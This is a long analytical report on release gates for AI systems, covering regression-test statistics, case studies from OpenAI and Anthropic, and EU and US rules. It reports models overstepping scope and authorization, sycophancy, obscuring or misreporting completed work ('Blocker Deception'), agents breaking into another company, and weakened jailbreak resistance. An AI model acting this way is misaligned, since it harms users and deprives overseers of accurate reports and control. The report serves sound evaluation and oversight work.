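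Choosing cases because the baseline passed them can also bias the comparison against the candidate. Some of those cases passed by luck and will do worse next time on any version. Cacioli analysed 187 questions that Llama 3 had answered correctly at least eight times out of ten, and found that 105 got worse on Llama 3.1 and none improved. Luck probably explains part of this decline. A team can avoid the problem by running the baseline again alongside the candidate instead of relying on the results that got a case into the suite.

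### Many tests at once

At the 5% level, a suite of 200 separate comparisons can produce about ten false alarms even if nothing has changed. The Holm correction, which Bhardwaj uses, keeps the chance of any false alarm across the whole suite at 5% or less. The team sorts the tests from the strongest evidence of a decline to the weakest. The first must be significant at 0.05/200, the second at 0.05/199, and so on. At the first test that falls short, the team stops and treats the decline in that test and all the remaining ones as unproven.

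This correction makes the gate miss more regressions. With ten runs per version, a case that always passed on the baseline now has to fail at least nine times to be first on the list and count as a regression. This is acceptable for 200 tests of writing style but would be absurd for the salary list, where the team would have to ignore eight leaks in ten runs just because it had also run 199 other tests.

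Kübler and colleagues offer three ways to combine results from several groups of tests:

- Adding up all the gains and losses works best when a decline is spread across the groups.
- Looking at the group with the largest standardised fall, and simulating how large that fall would be by chance, works best when only one group has got worse.
- Fisher's method, which combines the probabilities from the separate groups, is a compromise.

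One compressed version of Llama 3.1 was only 0.11 points worse overall, and the method that adds everything up didn't flag it. The other two methods did, with probabilities of about 1.4% and 1.3%. For the email assistant, the groups could be summaries, searches and outgoing mail, and the team would want to know if only one of them had got worse.

If a gate uses all three methods, each with a 5% false-alarm rate, and blocks a release when any of them raises an alarm, its overall false-alarm rate can reach 15%. The team should either choose one method before it sees the results or lower the false-alarm rate allowed for each.

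### Stopping early

Stopping a planned 200 runs after 30 saves time when the result is already clear. But if a team repeatedly checks an ordinary statistical test and stops as soon as the result is significant, it is more likely to mistake chance variation for a real difference than if it tests once at the end.

*You Don't Need To Stay in The Loop* (2026) measures how repeated checking affects a gate that decides whether to adopt a new control program for a robot. In simulations, the gate checked McNemar's test after every 100 attempts, up to 1,200. When the new program was no better than the old one, the gate still adopted it 16% of the time, about three times the intended rate. Two tests designed for repeated checking kept this error below 1%. When the new program was eight points better, one detected the improvement 86% of the time and the other 61%. According to *Agent Evaluation Without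 Ground Truth* (2026), companies already use tests of this kind to gate software releases.

Bhardwaj uses an older method, the sequential probability ratio test, which Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s for quality control. The team names two possibilities, for example that the pass rate is still 90% or that it has fallen to 80%, and keeps a running score:

- Each pass subtracts 0.118, the logarithm of 0.9/0.8.
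- Each failure adds 0.693, the logarithm of 0.2/0.1.
- The test ends with a pass if the score reaches −2.25, and with a fail if it reaches 2.89.

These end points hold false alarms to about 5% and misses to about 10%. Twenty passes in a row are enough to pass, and five failures in a row are enough to fail. On average, the test takes about 54 runs whether the pass rate is 90% or 80%, while a fixed-length test with the same error rates needs about 100. (Bhardwaj gives 34 for a version that has regressed, but the report's own formula gives about 54.) The method assumes the team knows the baseline's pass rate is 90%, but usually the team has only estimated it from a limited number of runs, so the real error rates are somewhat higher.

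*Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) presents a method from the UK AI Security Institute that keeps testing until it has estimated the pass rate precisely enough, for instance to within 2.5 percentage points, or until more runs barely improve the estimate. In nine experiments with about 2,000 planned runs each, the method would have skipped 57% to 97% of the runs. Stopping early gave average scores very close to those from the full experiments.

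A precise estimate is useful for reporting how well the assistant works, but it doesn't tell the team whether the candidate is worse than the baseline. Pilditch's method is deliberately slower to stop when the measured success rate is below 1%, so that it doesn't miss a rare success. For a security test, the team should therefore count the attack's successes, not the assistant's passes. Otherwise, a leak rate of 0.5% would appear as a pass rate of 99.5%, and the safeguard would not apply. The margins can also be unreliable. In a simulation, ranges that should have contained the true rate 94% of the time did so only about 80% of the time.

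### What reliable testing costs

For two separate samples, the number of runs needed per version is:

runs = (1.645 + 1.282)² × [b(1 − b) + c(1 − c)] / (b − c)²

Here b and c are the pass rates of the baseline and the candidate. The two constants correspond to a 5% chance of a false alarm and a 90% chance of detecting a real drop in the pass rate.

| Fall in pass rate | Approximate runs per version |
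|---|---|
| 90% to 70% | 65 |
| 90% to 80% | 215 |
| 90% to 85% | 750 |
| 90% to 88% | 4,200 |

Halving the fall that the team wants to detect more than triples the number of runs needed. By the formula above, which is Bhardwaj's, detecting a fall from 90% to 75% between two versions takes about 106 runs per version. Bhardwaj nevertheless recommends at most 30 runs per test for routine checks, and says this is adequate for detecting a fall of 15 points. In a comparison of two versions, 30 runs of each would detect that fall slightly less than half the time.

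The cost of testing depends mostly on what each run involves. Testing 50 tasks separately, with 215 runs on each of two versions, takes 21,500 runs. Bhardwaj estimates that a complex agent task on a leading model costs $5 to $15, so the total would be at least $107,500. The short tasks in Bhardwaj's experiments cost less than a tenth of a cent each on GPT-5.2, so 21,500 runs of those would cost about $19.

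If the team only wants to know whether average quality has fallen, it can run many different cases once each on both versions and use the paired test, instead of running every task 215 times. If the candidate fails 12% of the cases that the old version passed and passes 2% that the old version failed, with both percentages taken over all cases, about 120 cases are enough to detect the fall from 90% to 80%. Using different cases also covers more of what users ask for than repeating the same ones.

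### Can the cost fall by 78% or even 100%?

The evidence does not support Bhardwaj's claim that AgentAssay cuts the cost of regression testing by 78% to 100% with the same statistical guarantees. The report has a single author, and its main experiment included no regressions.

The 78% saving comes from Wald's test, which stopped after 22 runs instead of 100 every time because the agents passed every run. A real suite includes tests that sometimes fail, and these need more runs. The formulas suggest a saving of about half the runs when the pass rate is at one of the two values the team named, and less when it lies between them.

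Another part of the system compares "fingerprints" of the agent's behaviour, such as which tools it used, how many steps it took and how long its answer was. This could be valuable because an agent might start searching far more files than it needs while still giving correct answers. Bhardwaj reports that fingerprints detected 86% of behavioural changes (79% elsewhere in the same report), while pass rates detected none. But nobody had made the agents worse, and every run passed, so there was no fall in the pass rate to detect. Some or all of the flagged changes could be harmless variation, in which case a gate using fingerprints would block good releases. Bhardwaj says experiments with deliberate regressions are in preparation.

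The 100% saving comes from analysing recorded runs instead of doing new ones. Recordings can show which tools the old version used and whether it broke any rules, but not how a new version will behave, as Bhardwaj accepts in one of the report's theorems. They can still replace new runs of the baseline, so that only the candidate has to be run. That halves the cost, provided the test cases, the grading and the provider's model have not changed since the recordings were made.

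Two other shortcuts carry similar risks. One starts the next test with results from the previous version. Its error guarantees hold only if the two versions have similar pass rates, which is what the team is trying to find out. The other does most of the runs on a cheaper model and would miss a regression that affects only the expensive one.

Stopping early could plausibly halve the testing needed, and so could reusing baseline runs. Pairing the cases saves more when few of them change. Every method in the report still requires running the new model.

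### A stricter rule for critical findings

An average-quality test needs protection from false alarms, because blocking a release over a few unlucky summaries delays it for no benefit. For a critical finding, such as a leak, missing a regression is far worse than delaying a release. Bhardwaj's gate treats both the same way, so a clear failure on writing style blocks a release just as a leak does, and an inconclusive result on a leak goes to a person who may approve the release.

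For critical and high findings, one confirmed failure should block the release, even if every other run passes. A failure is confirmed when a person has checked the record and found that the forbidden action took place. The Holm correction doesn't apply here. If the team has not finished the required runs, the release should wait.

Some tests need far fewer than 299 runs. If the original flaw has returned in full and the attack again works 40% of the time, ten runs will catch it more than 99% of the time. The team can do these ten first and continue to 299 only if the attack fails every time. If an approval step outside the model blocks the email, one replayed run is enough to test that step. Only protections that depend on the model's behaviour need the large number of runs.

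The limits in this table are examples for the email assistant. A team should set its own before it sees any results.

| What the team is testing | Block the release if | Pass if | If the result is unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical finding, such as a leaked salary list | One confirmed leak occurs in any run | There are no leaks in 299 runs of the original attack or in the runs of its variants | Hold the release and finish the runs |
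| High finding | One confirmed failure occurs | There are no failures in 59 runs of each attack | Hold the release, or seek a waiver |
| Harmful answers, where zero is out of reach | The whole interval for the failure rate is above the agreed limit | The whole interval is below the limit | Do more runs, then hold the release |
| Core task with a required pass rate of 85% | The whole Wilson interval is below 85% | The whole interval is at or above 85% | Do more runs up to the budget, then let the product manager decide |
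| Average quality compared with the baseline | The paired test finds a significant fall of at least two points | There is no significant fall, and the suite is large enough to detect one of two points | Read the lost cases, then let the product manager decide |

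## What have release gates caught and missed in practice?

Companies rarely publish their release-gate decisions. The evidence comes from a few research papers, which give detailed scores for small systems, and from large developers' own accounts of failures, which give few numbers.

### Thirty-eight verdicts on a marketing assistant

In *Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate*, Alexandre Maiorano studies an assistant that answers questions about marketing data, built from eight agents running on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. He reports 38 runs of the test suite over four weeks and more than 20 internal releases. The main suite grew from 59 to 133 questions, partly because internal users kept finding new problems.

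The gate compared each run with five limits.

| Measure | Limit | Range over the 38 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed without a fault | At least 80% | 91.5% to 100% |
| Context kept over several turns of research | At least 90% | 100% every time |
| Time within which 95% of answers arrived | Under 15 seconds | 8.0 to 14.6 seconds |
| Safety tests passed | At least 95% | 96% to 100% |
| Answers citing evidence, where the question required it | At least 80% | 50% to 100% |

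The gate promoted any version that met all five limits, rejected any with a score far below its limit (for evidence, below 56%), and referred the rest to the engineers. Thirty-six runs led to promotion, two to rejection and none to referral. The rejections were the first two runs, in which the assistant cited evidence only 50% of the time. By the third run it did so every time.

Promotion did not mean that customers received the new version. The company was still testing the assistant internally and had not launched it.

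### How much did that gate really catch?

Maiorano counts it as a success that the gate promoted no "severe failures", but he treats a run as a severe failure if the gate rejects it, so the gate could not have promoted one. Testing the claim would require separate evidence, such as complaints from staff who used each version. The paper also reports that no promoted version led to a rejection in a later run, but the later runs used the same gate, so a fault that its tests could not detect would have stayed hidden for all four weeks.

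Maiorano then recalculated the verdicts with parts of the gate removed. Without the evidence limit, the gate would have promoted the two rejected runs. Removing the safety limit changed no verdict, and no run broke the other three limits, so a gate that checked only for evidence would have made the same 38 decisions. The other limits may still be worth having, since a serious safety failure could have come in the fifth week, but the study can't show that they work.

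Even the evidence result is weaker than it looks. The check detects whether an answer contains a citation, so an assistant could pass it by citing a source that doesn't support the answer. The scores are also consistent with a small number of questions (86% could be six out of seven), so the two rejections may depend on a few answers.

It is also unclear whether the evidence limit was set before the runs it rejected. The paper says that all the limits came from tests done before the four-week study. But it also says the 80% limit was meant to separate citation failures from normal variation, and it names the two rejected runs as the failures. If Maiorano had seen those runs before settling on 80%, the gate's only catch was partly a result of how the limit was chosen.

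At least one safety test failed in 36 of the 38 runs, but 34 of those runs still led to promotion because a 96% pass rate clears the 95% limit. The two runs without a failure used a shortened suite of 13 questions. The pass rate was 97% in all 18 runs of the 59-question and 86-question suites, which suggests that the same test or tests kept failing and nobody fixed the cause.

One of the paper's sample attacks tells the assistant to reveal the key to the customer database, while other tests in the same group check the assistant's tone. A leaked key and a rude reply count equally against the pass rate. If the rule had been that no critical or high-severity finding could remain open, someone would have had to review and rate each failure before promoting the version.

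Task success declined over the four weeks, which Maiorano attributes to harder questions. The individual runs support this. Success dropped from 100% to 94% when the suite grew from 59 to 86 questions, from 100% to 93% when it grew from 88 to 106, and from 99% to 95.5% when it grew to 133, and it climbed back to nearly 100% between these drops.

Maiorano also argues that the overall decline is evidence against the team having tuned the assistant to its own tests. The recoveries weaken that argument. If the team had fixed only the current test questions, results would also have dropped whenever new questions were added and recovered as the team dealt with them. Test questions hidden from the team could have settled the matter.

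The assistant also got slower. 95% of answers typically arrived within about 10 seconds in the early runs and about 14 seconds in the last five. The gate never failed a run for slowness because this time always stayed under the 15-second limit. Harder questions probably explain some of the slowdown, but it is impossible to tell how much without a fixed set of questions.

The simplified code that the paper provides for other teams to adapt treats a higher number as better for all five measures, which is wrong for response time. The printed gate would therefore reject any version that answered within 10.5 seconds and refer any other that answered within 15. It would have promoted none of the 38 runs. The software used in the study evidently handled response time correctly, but the error shows why a team should test its gate on a version it knows to be good as well as on one it knows to be bad.

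### Deliberately damaged instructions

The sabotage experiment described earlier comes from Maiorano's other paper, *LLM Readiness Harness*. The paper's gate blocked both damaged versions of a ticket-sorting system on two sets of tickets, one from customer support and one from IT. One version lacked the system's safety constraints, and the other had a subtler change to how it chose a department for each ticket.

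The first version was easy to block because Maiorano had removed the rules that the policy test checks, and five tickets would have been enough to reveal the problem. Accidental regressions, however, tend to affect only a few cases or a behaviour that nobody thought to test. The paper also reports gate verdicts only for sabotaged versions, so a gate that blocked everything would have had the same perfect record.

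One result does support having a separate policy check. On the customer-support tickets, the version without safety constraints failed every policy check, but it was faster than the original and sent 35% of tickets to the right department, compared with 28%. A team that looked only at accuracy and speed would have preferred it, although the accuracy difference is only four tickets and could be luck.

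Maiorano did not plan the most interesting regression in the paper. It appeared in a comparison of two ordinary versions of the instructions, each tested three times on 200 tickets from each set. The second version added reminders about policy and a stricter output format, but compliance with policy went down.

| Change to the instructions | Policy pass rate, customer support | Policy pass rate, IT | Gate |
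|---|---|---|---|
| Safety constraints removed | Down 97 points | Down 93 points | Blocked |
| Routing subtly altered | Down 8 points | Down 2 points | Blocked |
| Ordinary revision | Down 8 points | Down 8 points | No verdict reported |

An edit intended as an improvement therefore reduced policy compliance at least as much as the subtler act of sabotage did. The paper's discussion of the revision covers its speed and routing accuracy but not the fall in compliance. If the gate's limits had also applied to the revision, the gate would presumably have blocked it, and that would have been a better demonstration than any of the planned ones.

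### GPT-4o and the missing test for flattery

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT, that made the model sycophantic. The new version flattered people and encouraged their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later and published a post-mortem, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, in early May.

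The update combined several changes, including a new training signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened the main training signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

OpenAI's automated evaluations looked good before the release. So did an A/B test, which compared the reactions of a small group of users given the new version with everyone else's. Some expert testers who tried the model by hand said it felt slightly off, but they were mostly concerned about its tone and style and did not specifically report sycophancy. None of the tests required for a release measured sycophancy.

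OpenAI released the model because its numbers were good, despite a few testers' vague unease, and later called this the wrong decision. The decision is easier to criticise with hindsight, since a company that stopped every release over such unease would release very little. The main weakness was that the numbers were less independent than they appeared. The A/B test measured whether users liked the model, and training had partly rewarded the same thing. Because people often like being agreed with, a model that had learned to flatter would do well in both training and the A/B test.

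OpenAI's Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave, already included a rule against sycophancy, but OpenAI had no test that could stop a release if the model broke it. A simple test could have a user announce a plainly bad plan, such as putting all his savings into a friend's restaurant, and check whether the model mentions the risk.

Afterwards, OpenAI said it would treat behaviour problems, including hallucination, deception, reliability and personality, as reasons to block a launch. It promised to block launches on the basis of rough measurements or testers' impressions if necessary, even when an A/B test looked good. It also planned to add sycophancy evaluations to its release process and let some users try new versions early and comment on them.

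This is a sensible change, but "personality" has no obvious pass mark, and testers will rarely agree about it. A team that adopts the same policy should decide who can block a release based on an impression and what evidence is enough to overrule them.

### Anthropic's post-mortems

In August and early September 2025, many users complained that Claude had become worse. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, published that September, traced the complaints to three bugs in the systems that run the models. The bugs overlapped in time, which made them hard to tell apart.

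- Some requests to Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers set up for much longer documents. At first this affected 0.8% of the model's requests, but a routine change to how the company distributed traffic raised the share to 16% in the worst hour.
- A faulty server setting occasionally made the model choose words it should almost never choose, such as a Thai word in the middle of an English answer.
- Software that picks out the most likely next words sometimes left out the likeliest one, because of a fault in the program that translates code for Google's AI chips.

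The third bug came from removing a workaround that Anthropic's engineers had added for a related problem in December 2024. In August they fixed what they believed was the cause and took the workaround out, not knowing that it had also been hiding a deeper fault.

Anthropic normally checks changes with benchmarks, safety evaluations and performance measurements, and tries them first on a small group of servers or users. These checks missed the problems users were noticing. Anthropic said that its evaluations were noisy and that Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, so an answer could go wrong in the middle and still pass. It also said that the symptoms differed between hardware platforms and that privacy rules limited how far engineers could look at the conversations users were complaining about.

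The first bug was difficult to find with a benchmark. If 0.8% of requests go to the wrong server, about eight questions in a set of 1,000 will be affected, and the average score will fall by at most about 0.8 percentage points. Ordinary variation between runs could easily hide a drop that small. Some customers were affected much more than the average implies, because someone whose request went to the wrong server was likely to be sent there again.

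Anthropic responded by developing more sensitive evaluations and running them continuously on the systems that serve customers. Testing those systems continuously is important because the model's weights had not changed, so even a perfect test of the model before release could have missed all of these bugs. The company also added a check for unexpected characters to its release process.

A second post-mortem, *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, followed in April 2026. Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, had again complained for weeks. The causes were again three separate changes, this time in the software around the model.

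Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default amount of reasoning to make it faster. Its tests showed slightly weaker results and much shorter waits, and Anthropic judged that users would accept the tradeoff. They did not, so Anthropic reversed the change. The tests had measured the tradeoff correctly, but Anthropic misjudged how users would respond to it.

The second change was supposed to clear old reasoning just once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. Because of a bug, it kept clearing the reasoning at every later step, so Claude seemed forgetful and repeated itself. The bug got through code reviews, automated tests and the company's own use of the product. It appeared only when someone resumed an idle session, which testers seldom do.

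The third change was an instruction to keep answers short. Anthropic tested it for several weeks and saw no regression in the evaluations it chose. When it later ran a wider set, one evaluation showed a drop of 3%. The company has since promised to run a broad set of evaluations for each model whenever it changes these instructions. This is the right remedy for the third problem, but it probably would not have caught the second, which required a test that left a session idle for an hour.

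### GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI held back

On 28 September 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. OpenAI confirmed this the same day. In a statement quoted in CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*, Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the company dropped the plan because the model fell short in staying within its scope and authorization and in how it told users about the work it had done.

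GPT-6.1 sometimes continued without asking for permission, and Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that it also relied on external tools when this was unsafe. TechRadar's *OpenAI pulls new AI model release following widespread security worries* says that the model obscured what it had done and gave a false impression of which tasks it had completed.

The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* reports that Jain told the Journal GPT-6.1 did worse than the previous version in two safety evaluations. Both results appear to be regressions from this published comparison, but the Journal did not name the evaluations, and the news reports give neither the scores nor the limits.

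GPT-6.1 was also less likely than earlier models to give up when a task became difficult, which OpenAI calls avoiding "laziness". Jain described a trade-off between this persistence and staying within scope. For example, if a user asks the email assistant to send a client a contract that is too large to attach, a lazy assistant would report that it can't be done, while a persistent one might upload the contract to a public file-sharing site and send the link. That completes the task, but the user never agreed to put the contract on a public site. Training that rewards finished tasks will favour the persistent assistant unless something else penalises the upload.

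A gate should score persistence and scope separately and set a threshold for each. If it averaged the two scores, a model could make up for exceeding its scope by finishing more tasks.

OpenAI was already testing for both kinds of failure. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published on 3 September, has sections on obeying restrictions and on avoiding deceptive interactions with users, including a test with a broken search tool. After its agents broke into the company Hugging Face during an evaluation that July, OpenAI had also built a test of whether a model goes beyond its authorised target when a task is difficult or impossible. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without the safeguards of the finished product, and GPT-6 Astra 0%.

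Mint reports, however, that in a different test the UK AI Security Institute found GPT-6 Astra more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to carry out unauthorised attacks on software suppliers in a simulation. Both results can be correct because the tests posed different situations. Together they suggest that "stays within scope" covers several behaviours, and that a model can improve on the one its developer has just tested while getting worse on another.

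It also matters more when a very capable model acts outside its scope. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says that GPT-6 Astra, given the right tools and access, can find unknown security flaws and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

People outside the company mostly welcomed the decision. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, compared releasing the model to selling a car whose brakes sometimes fail. He added that the published information does not show how likely GPT-6.1 was to cause harm. It is therefore unclear whether the gate prevented a serious incident or held back a model only slightly worse than the one people were already using.

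### The release of GPT-6.2

OpenAI said it would look for the cause of the regression and keep working on the underlying model, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*. It released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026).

According to OpenAI's summary of the tests, which the blogger thezvi quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but were more likely to leave out known obstacles when they reported their work. For example, an email assistant might announce that it had sent the contracts without mentioning that one had bounced. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a section headed "Blocker Deception".

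OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 partly because it misreported its work, then seven weeks later released GPT-6.2, which was worse than GPT-6 Astra in a very similar respect. This may be reasonable, since GPT-6.2 could have regressed much less than GPT-6.1 did, or OpenAI may consider an omission less serious than a false claim. But without knowing OpenAI's limits, nobody outside the company can tell whether GPT-6.2 met the standard that GPT-6.1 failed or whether OpenAI in effect waived it.

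The same summary describes a regression that the tests caught in time for OpenAI to act. Both new models had become easier to jailbreak, so the company adjusted what they refuse. thezvi considers this only a partial repair, and would also like OpenAI to show more curiosity about why some scores fell. Still, finding such a decline before release is better than leaving it to outsiders, as seems to have happened when Franco measured weaker resistance to persuasion in Anthropic's Fable 5.1.

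OpenAI seems to have somewhat changed when its model keeps working and when it asks permission. According to Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Publishes Prompting Guidance For GPT-6.2 Astra*, OpenAI warns in its guide that the model may propose a next step and wait for confirmation when the user's intention is unclear. For developers who want it to keep going, OpenAI suggests telling it to make reasonable, reversible assumptions and to check before doing anything irreversible.

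The product team now controls part of the trade-off. A developer who tires of the pauses could copy the first half of that advice without the second, which is another way a harmless-looking edit can undo an approval step that depends on the model.

### Comparing the cases

| Case | What the tests measured | Who decided | Did the criterion exist beforehand? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marketing assistant | Five scores, including evidence and safety | Software | Yes, though the evidence limit may have come later | Two runs rejected |
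| Damaged instructions | Policy compliance, routing and speed | Software | Yes | All sabotaged versions blocked |
| GPT-4o | Quality, safety and users' preferences | OpenAI, despite some testers' doubts | As a written principle, with no test for it | Released and withdrawn |
| Claude, 2025 | Benchmarks, safety and performance | Anthropic | Yes, but the tests were too coarse | Users noticed first |
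| Claude Code, 2026 | Coding ability and ordinary software faults | Anthropic | For some of the problems | Users noticed first |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | Scope and honest reporting, among others | OpenAI | Yes as tests, with no limit made public | Held back |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Much the same | OpenAI | Yes as tests, with no limit made public | Released with a known decline |

In the two research papers, software compared scores with numerical limits. It stopped some large failures and a routing change that lowered policy compliance by only 8 points on one set of tickets and 2 on the other. People made the decisions in the other cases. They could weigh factors that no formula covered, but this helped only when they already had a test for the problem. OpenAI's staff had a warning about GPT-4o but could not say what it meant. With GPT-6.1, they could point to two evaluations on which the model had got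 worse.

In September 2026, OpenAI held back a model partly for being deceptive, a problem that had been on its list of launch-blocking problems since May 2025. This is consistent with OpenAI having learned from GPT-4o and the new policy working, but the decision could also be explained by concern for its reputation. OpenAI's agents had broken into another company that summer, and OpenAI was under heavy public scrutiny, so releasing a model known to exceed its authority would have been unusually risky.

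We also can't tell from these cases how often gates work. A missed regression usually becomes public because customers complain. When a gate catches one, the developer usually fixes it and says nothing, and the GPT-6.1 case became public because a newspaper found out. The public record therefore probably understates how often gates catch regressions. It may also make developers look more careful than they are, since they have little reason to announce that they released a model despite a failed test.

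Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford told the Science Media Centre that OpenAI had not publicly defined the two standards GPT-6.1 failed to meet. He also warned that training a model to do better on the tests that exposed a problem does not necessarily remove the problem. He was glad OpenAI had stopped the release, but thought such decisions should not depend only on a company's voluntary process.

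## What do laws and standards require before release?

None of the laws, codes and guidance described below requires a company to close every critical and high finding before it releases an AI system. The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act comes closest, because from December 2027 it will ban products with known exploitable vulnerabilities. The EU's AI Act will require companies to test some systems against limits that the companies themselves set in advance. Most of the other texts are voluntary or regulate how a company decides whether to release a system.

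### Who has to comply, and from when?

The AI Act's strictest testing rules apply to "high-risk" systems, which the Act defines mainly by their use. According to the National Law Review, they include AI used in employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. AI built into some regulated products, such as medical devices, can also be high-risk. The email assistant probably isn't high-risk, but it could become so if the product team sold it for ranking job applicants.

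The rules for the listed uses were due to apply from August 2026. The European Union postponed them through an amending law known as the Omnibus, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), partly because the technical standards that explain how to comply were late.

Developers of the most capable general-purpose models have separate duties. The legal text, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55*, requires them to evaluate their models, attack the models to find weaknesses, and reduce "systemic" risks, which are those that could affect society on a large scale. Developers can show compliance by following the EU's voluntary Code of Practice. Its *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) covers only these models, so the provider of the email assistant's model might follow it, but the product team has no duties under it.

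The Cyber Resilience Act covers hardware and software that connect to a device or network. It would apply to an email assistant that people install on their computers, but generally not to one that exists only as a website.

| Text | Who follows it | Status | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, high-risk rules | Companies that put high-risk systems on the EU market | Law | 2 December 2027 for listed uses, 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products |
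| AI Act, ban on intimate images and child abuse material | Providers and users of any AI system in the EU | Law | 2 December 2026 |
| AI Act, Article 55 | Developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | Law | 2 August 2025 |
| EU Code of Practice, safety chapter | Developers of those models that sign it | Voluntary | July 2025 |
| Cyber Resilience Act | Manufacturers of connected products | Law | 11 December 2027, with some reporting duties from September 2026 |
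| Generative AI Profile and secure-development guidance from NIST, the US standards institute | Any organisation that chooses to | Guidance | July 2024 |
| UK AI cyber security code, and the European standard ETSI based on it | Any organisation that chooses to | Voluntary | UK code January 2025, European standard EN 304 223 a year later |
| Change control plans of the FDA, the US medical device regulator | Device makers that ask for one | Law, with guidance on details | Law 2022, final guidance December 2024 |
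| California's SB 53 | Developers of the largest models, with revenue above $500 million | Law | 1 January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Large developers of the most capable models | Law | 1 January 2027 |
| New York City's Local Law 144 | Employers and agencies using automated hiring tools | Law | Enforced since July 2023 |
| Illinois' HB 3773 | Employers using AI in employment decisions | Law | 1 January 2026 |

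The next table compares the texts on four questions about a release. For the voluntary texts, "yes" means that the text recommends the step or that signatories promise to take it.

| Text | Test before release? | Set pass criteria first? | Fix known serious flaws? | Retest after a change? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, high-risk rules | Yes | Yes | Only as far as needed to make the remaining risk acceptable | New assessment after a "substantial modification" |
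| AI Act, ban on certain images | Not explicitly | No | Yes, through adequate safeguards against these images | Not explicitly |
| AI Act, Article 55 | Yes, but with no stated timing | No | Must reduce systemic risks | Not explicitly |
| EU Code of Practice | Yes | Yes | Only as far as needed to make the risk acceptable | Yes, before a significant update |
| Cyber Resilience Act | Yes, to show compliance | No | Yes, if exploitable | New assessment after a "substantial modification" |
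| NIST guidance | Yes | Yes | In order of priority, though a company may accept a risk | Yes |
| UK code and ETSI standard | Yes | No | Updates where possible | Yes, after a major update |
| FDA change control plan | Yes | Yes | A separate law requires patches | Yes, for each planned change |
| California | Must publish its assessment process and results | Must describe its own thresholds | No | New report for a substantially modified model |
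| New York State | Similar to California | Similar to California | No | Similar to California |
| New York City | Yes, for bias | No | No | Yearly audit |
| Illinois | No | No | No, but discriminatory use is illegal | No |

### Who chooses the pass mark?

The European Commission's *Article 9* contains the AI Act's main testing rule. A provider must test a high-risk system before putting it on the market, using "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit the system's purpose. For a tool that ranks job applicants, the provider might require in advance that equally qualified men and women be shortlisted at rates within two percentage points of each other.

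The rule in Article 9 allows for the same test passing on one run and failing on another, but it gives no numbers, confidence level or minimum number of runs. It also doesn't require a comparison with the previous version, so a system could get slightly worse with each release and still pass as long as it stayed above the limit.

Under the European Commission's *Article 43*, providers assess their own systems for nearly all the listed uses and decide whether those systems pass. Some biometric systems need an outside assessor, and AI in regulated products follows the assessment procedure for that product.

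Standards may eventually make the requirements more specific. *The first draft AI Act standard for public consultation*, by the law firm CMS, describes a draft quality management standard. Once the EU cites the standard in its Official Journal, companies that follow it will be presumed to comply with the legal requirements it covers. But the standard deals with procedures such as design controls and record-keeping, so it is unlikely to set a limit on the number of biased rankings.

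The Code of Practice for general-purpose models comes closer to a release gate. A developer that signs it promises to define which systemic risks it will accept and to decide on that basis whether to proceed. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025) summarises this as a "go/no-go" decision. But the developer writes most of the criteria, and they concern dangers such as help with weapons of mass destruction, so a model could pass and still leave the email assistant open to the salary-list attack.

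CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, nevertheless considers the chapter a large advance on current industry practice if developers adopt it widely. The chapter could also make decisions like the one to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra easier to check, because developers must give the EU's AI Office their criteria and reasons. The public, however, may see only a summary.

NIST's Generative AI Profile recommends minimum performance thresholds and a go/no-go review before deployment, but it doesn't give numbers either. The UK code requires developers who follow it to test a system before release and recommends independent security testers, but it doesn't mention pass marks.

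California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework that explains how they assess catastrophic risks and how they use those assessments when deciding whether to deploy a model. With each new model, a developer must publish a summary of its risk assessment results and say how far outside evaluators were involved. The law doesn't require an independent audit. A developer that breaks its own framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation.

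A voluntary release gate becomes legally enforceable if the developer includes it in the framework. This gives the developer's lawyers a reason to keep the wording vague, because promising to block a release at a stated failure rate carries more legal risk than promising to "consider" the results.

The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 would have banned large developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The final version dropped the ban and follows California's approach instead.

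New York City requires employers to get an independent bias audit of an automated hiring tool within the year before they use it, and to publish a summary of the audit. The law sets no pass mark, so a poor result doesn't by itself stop an employer from using the tool. Illinois bans employers from using AI in a way that discriminates but doesn't require them to test for discrimination beforehand.

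### Which known flaws must a company fix?

The Cyber Resilience Act requires products to reach the market "without known exploitable vulnerabilities". An exploitable vulnerability is one that an attacker could effectively use under practical conditions, even if nobody has used it yet.

This requirement depends on whether an attack is practical, unlike a rule about critical and high findings, which depends on severity ratings. A medium finding that an attacker can easily exploit could block a product, while a critical flaw that no attacker could reach in practice might not. However, the manufacturer applies the requirement based on its own risk assessment, which leaves it some room for judgement.

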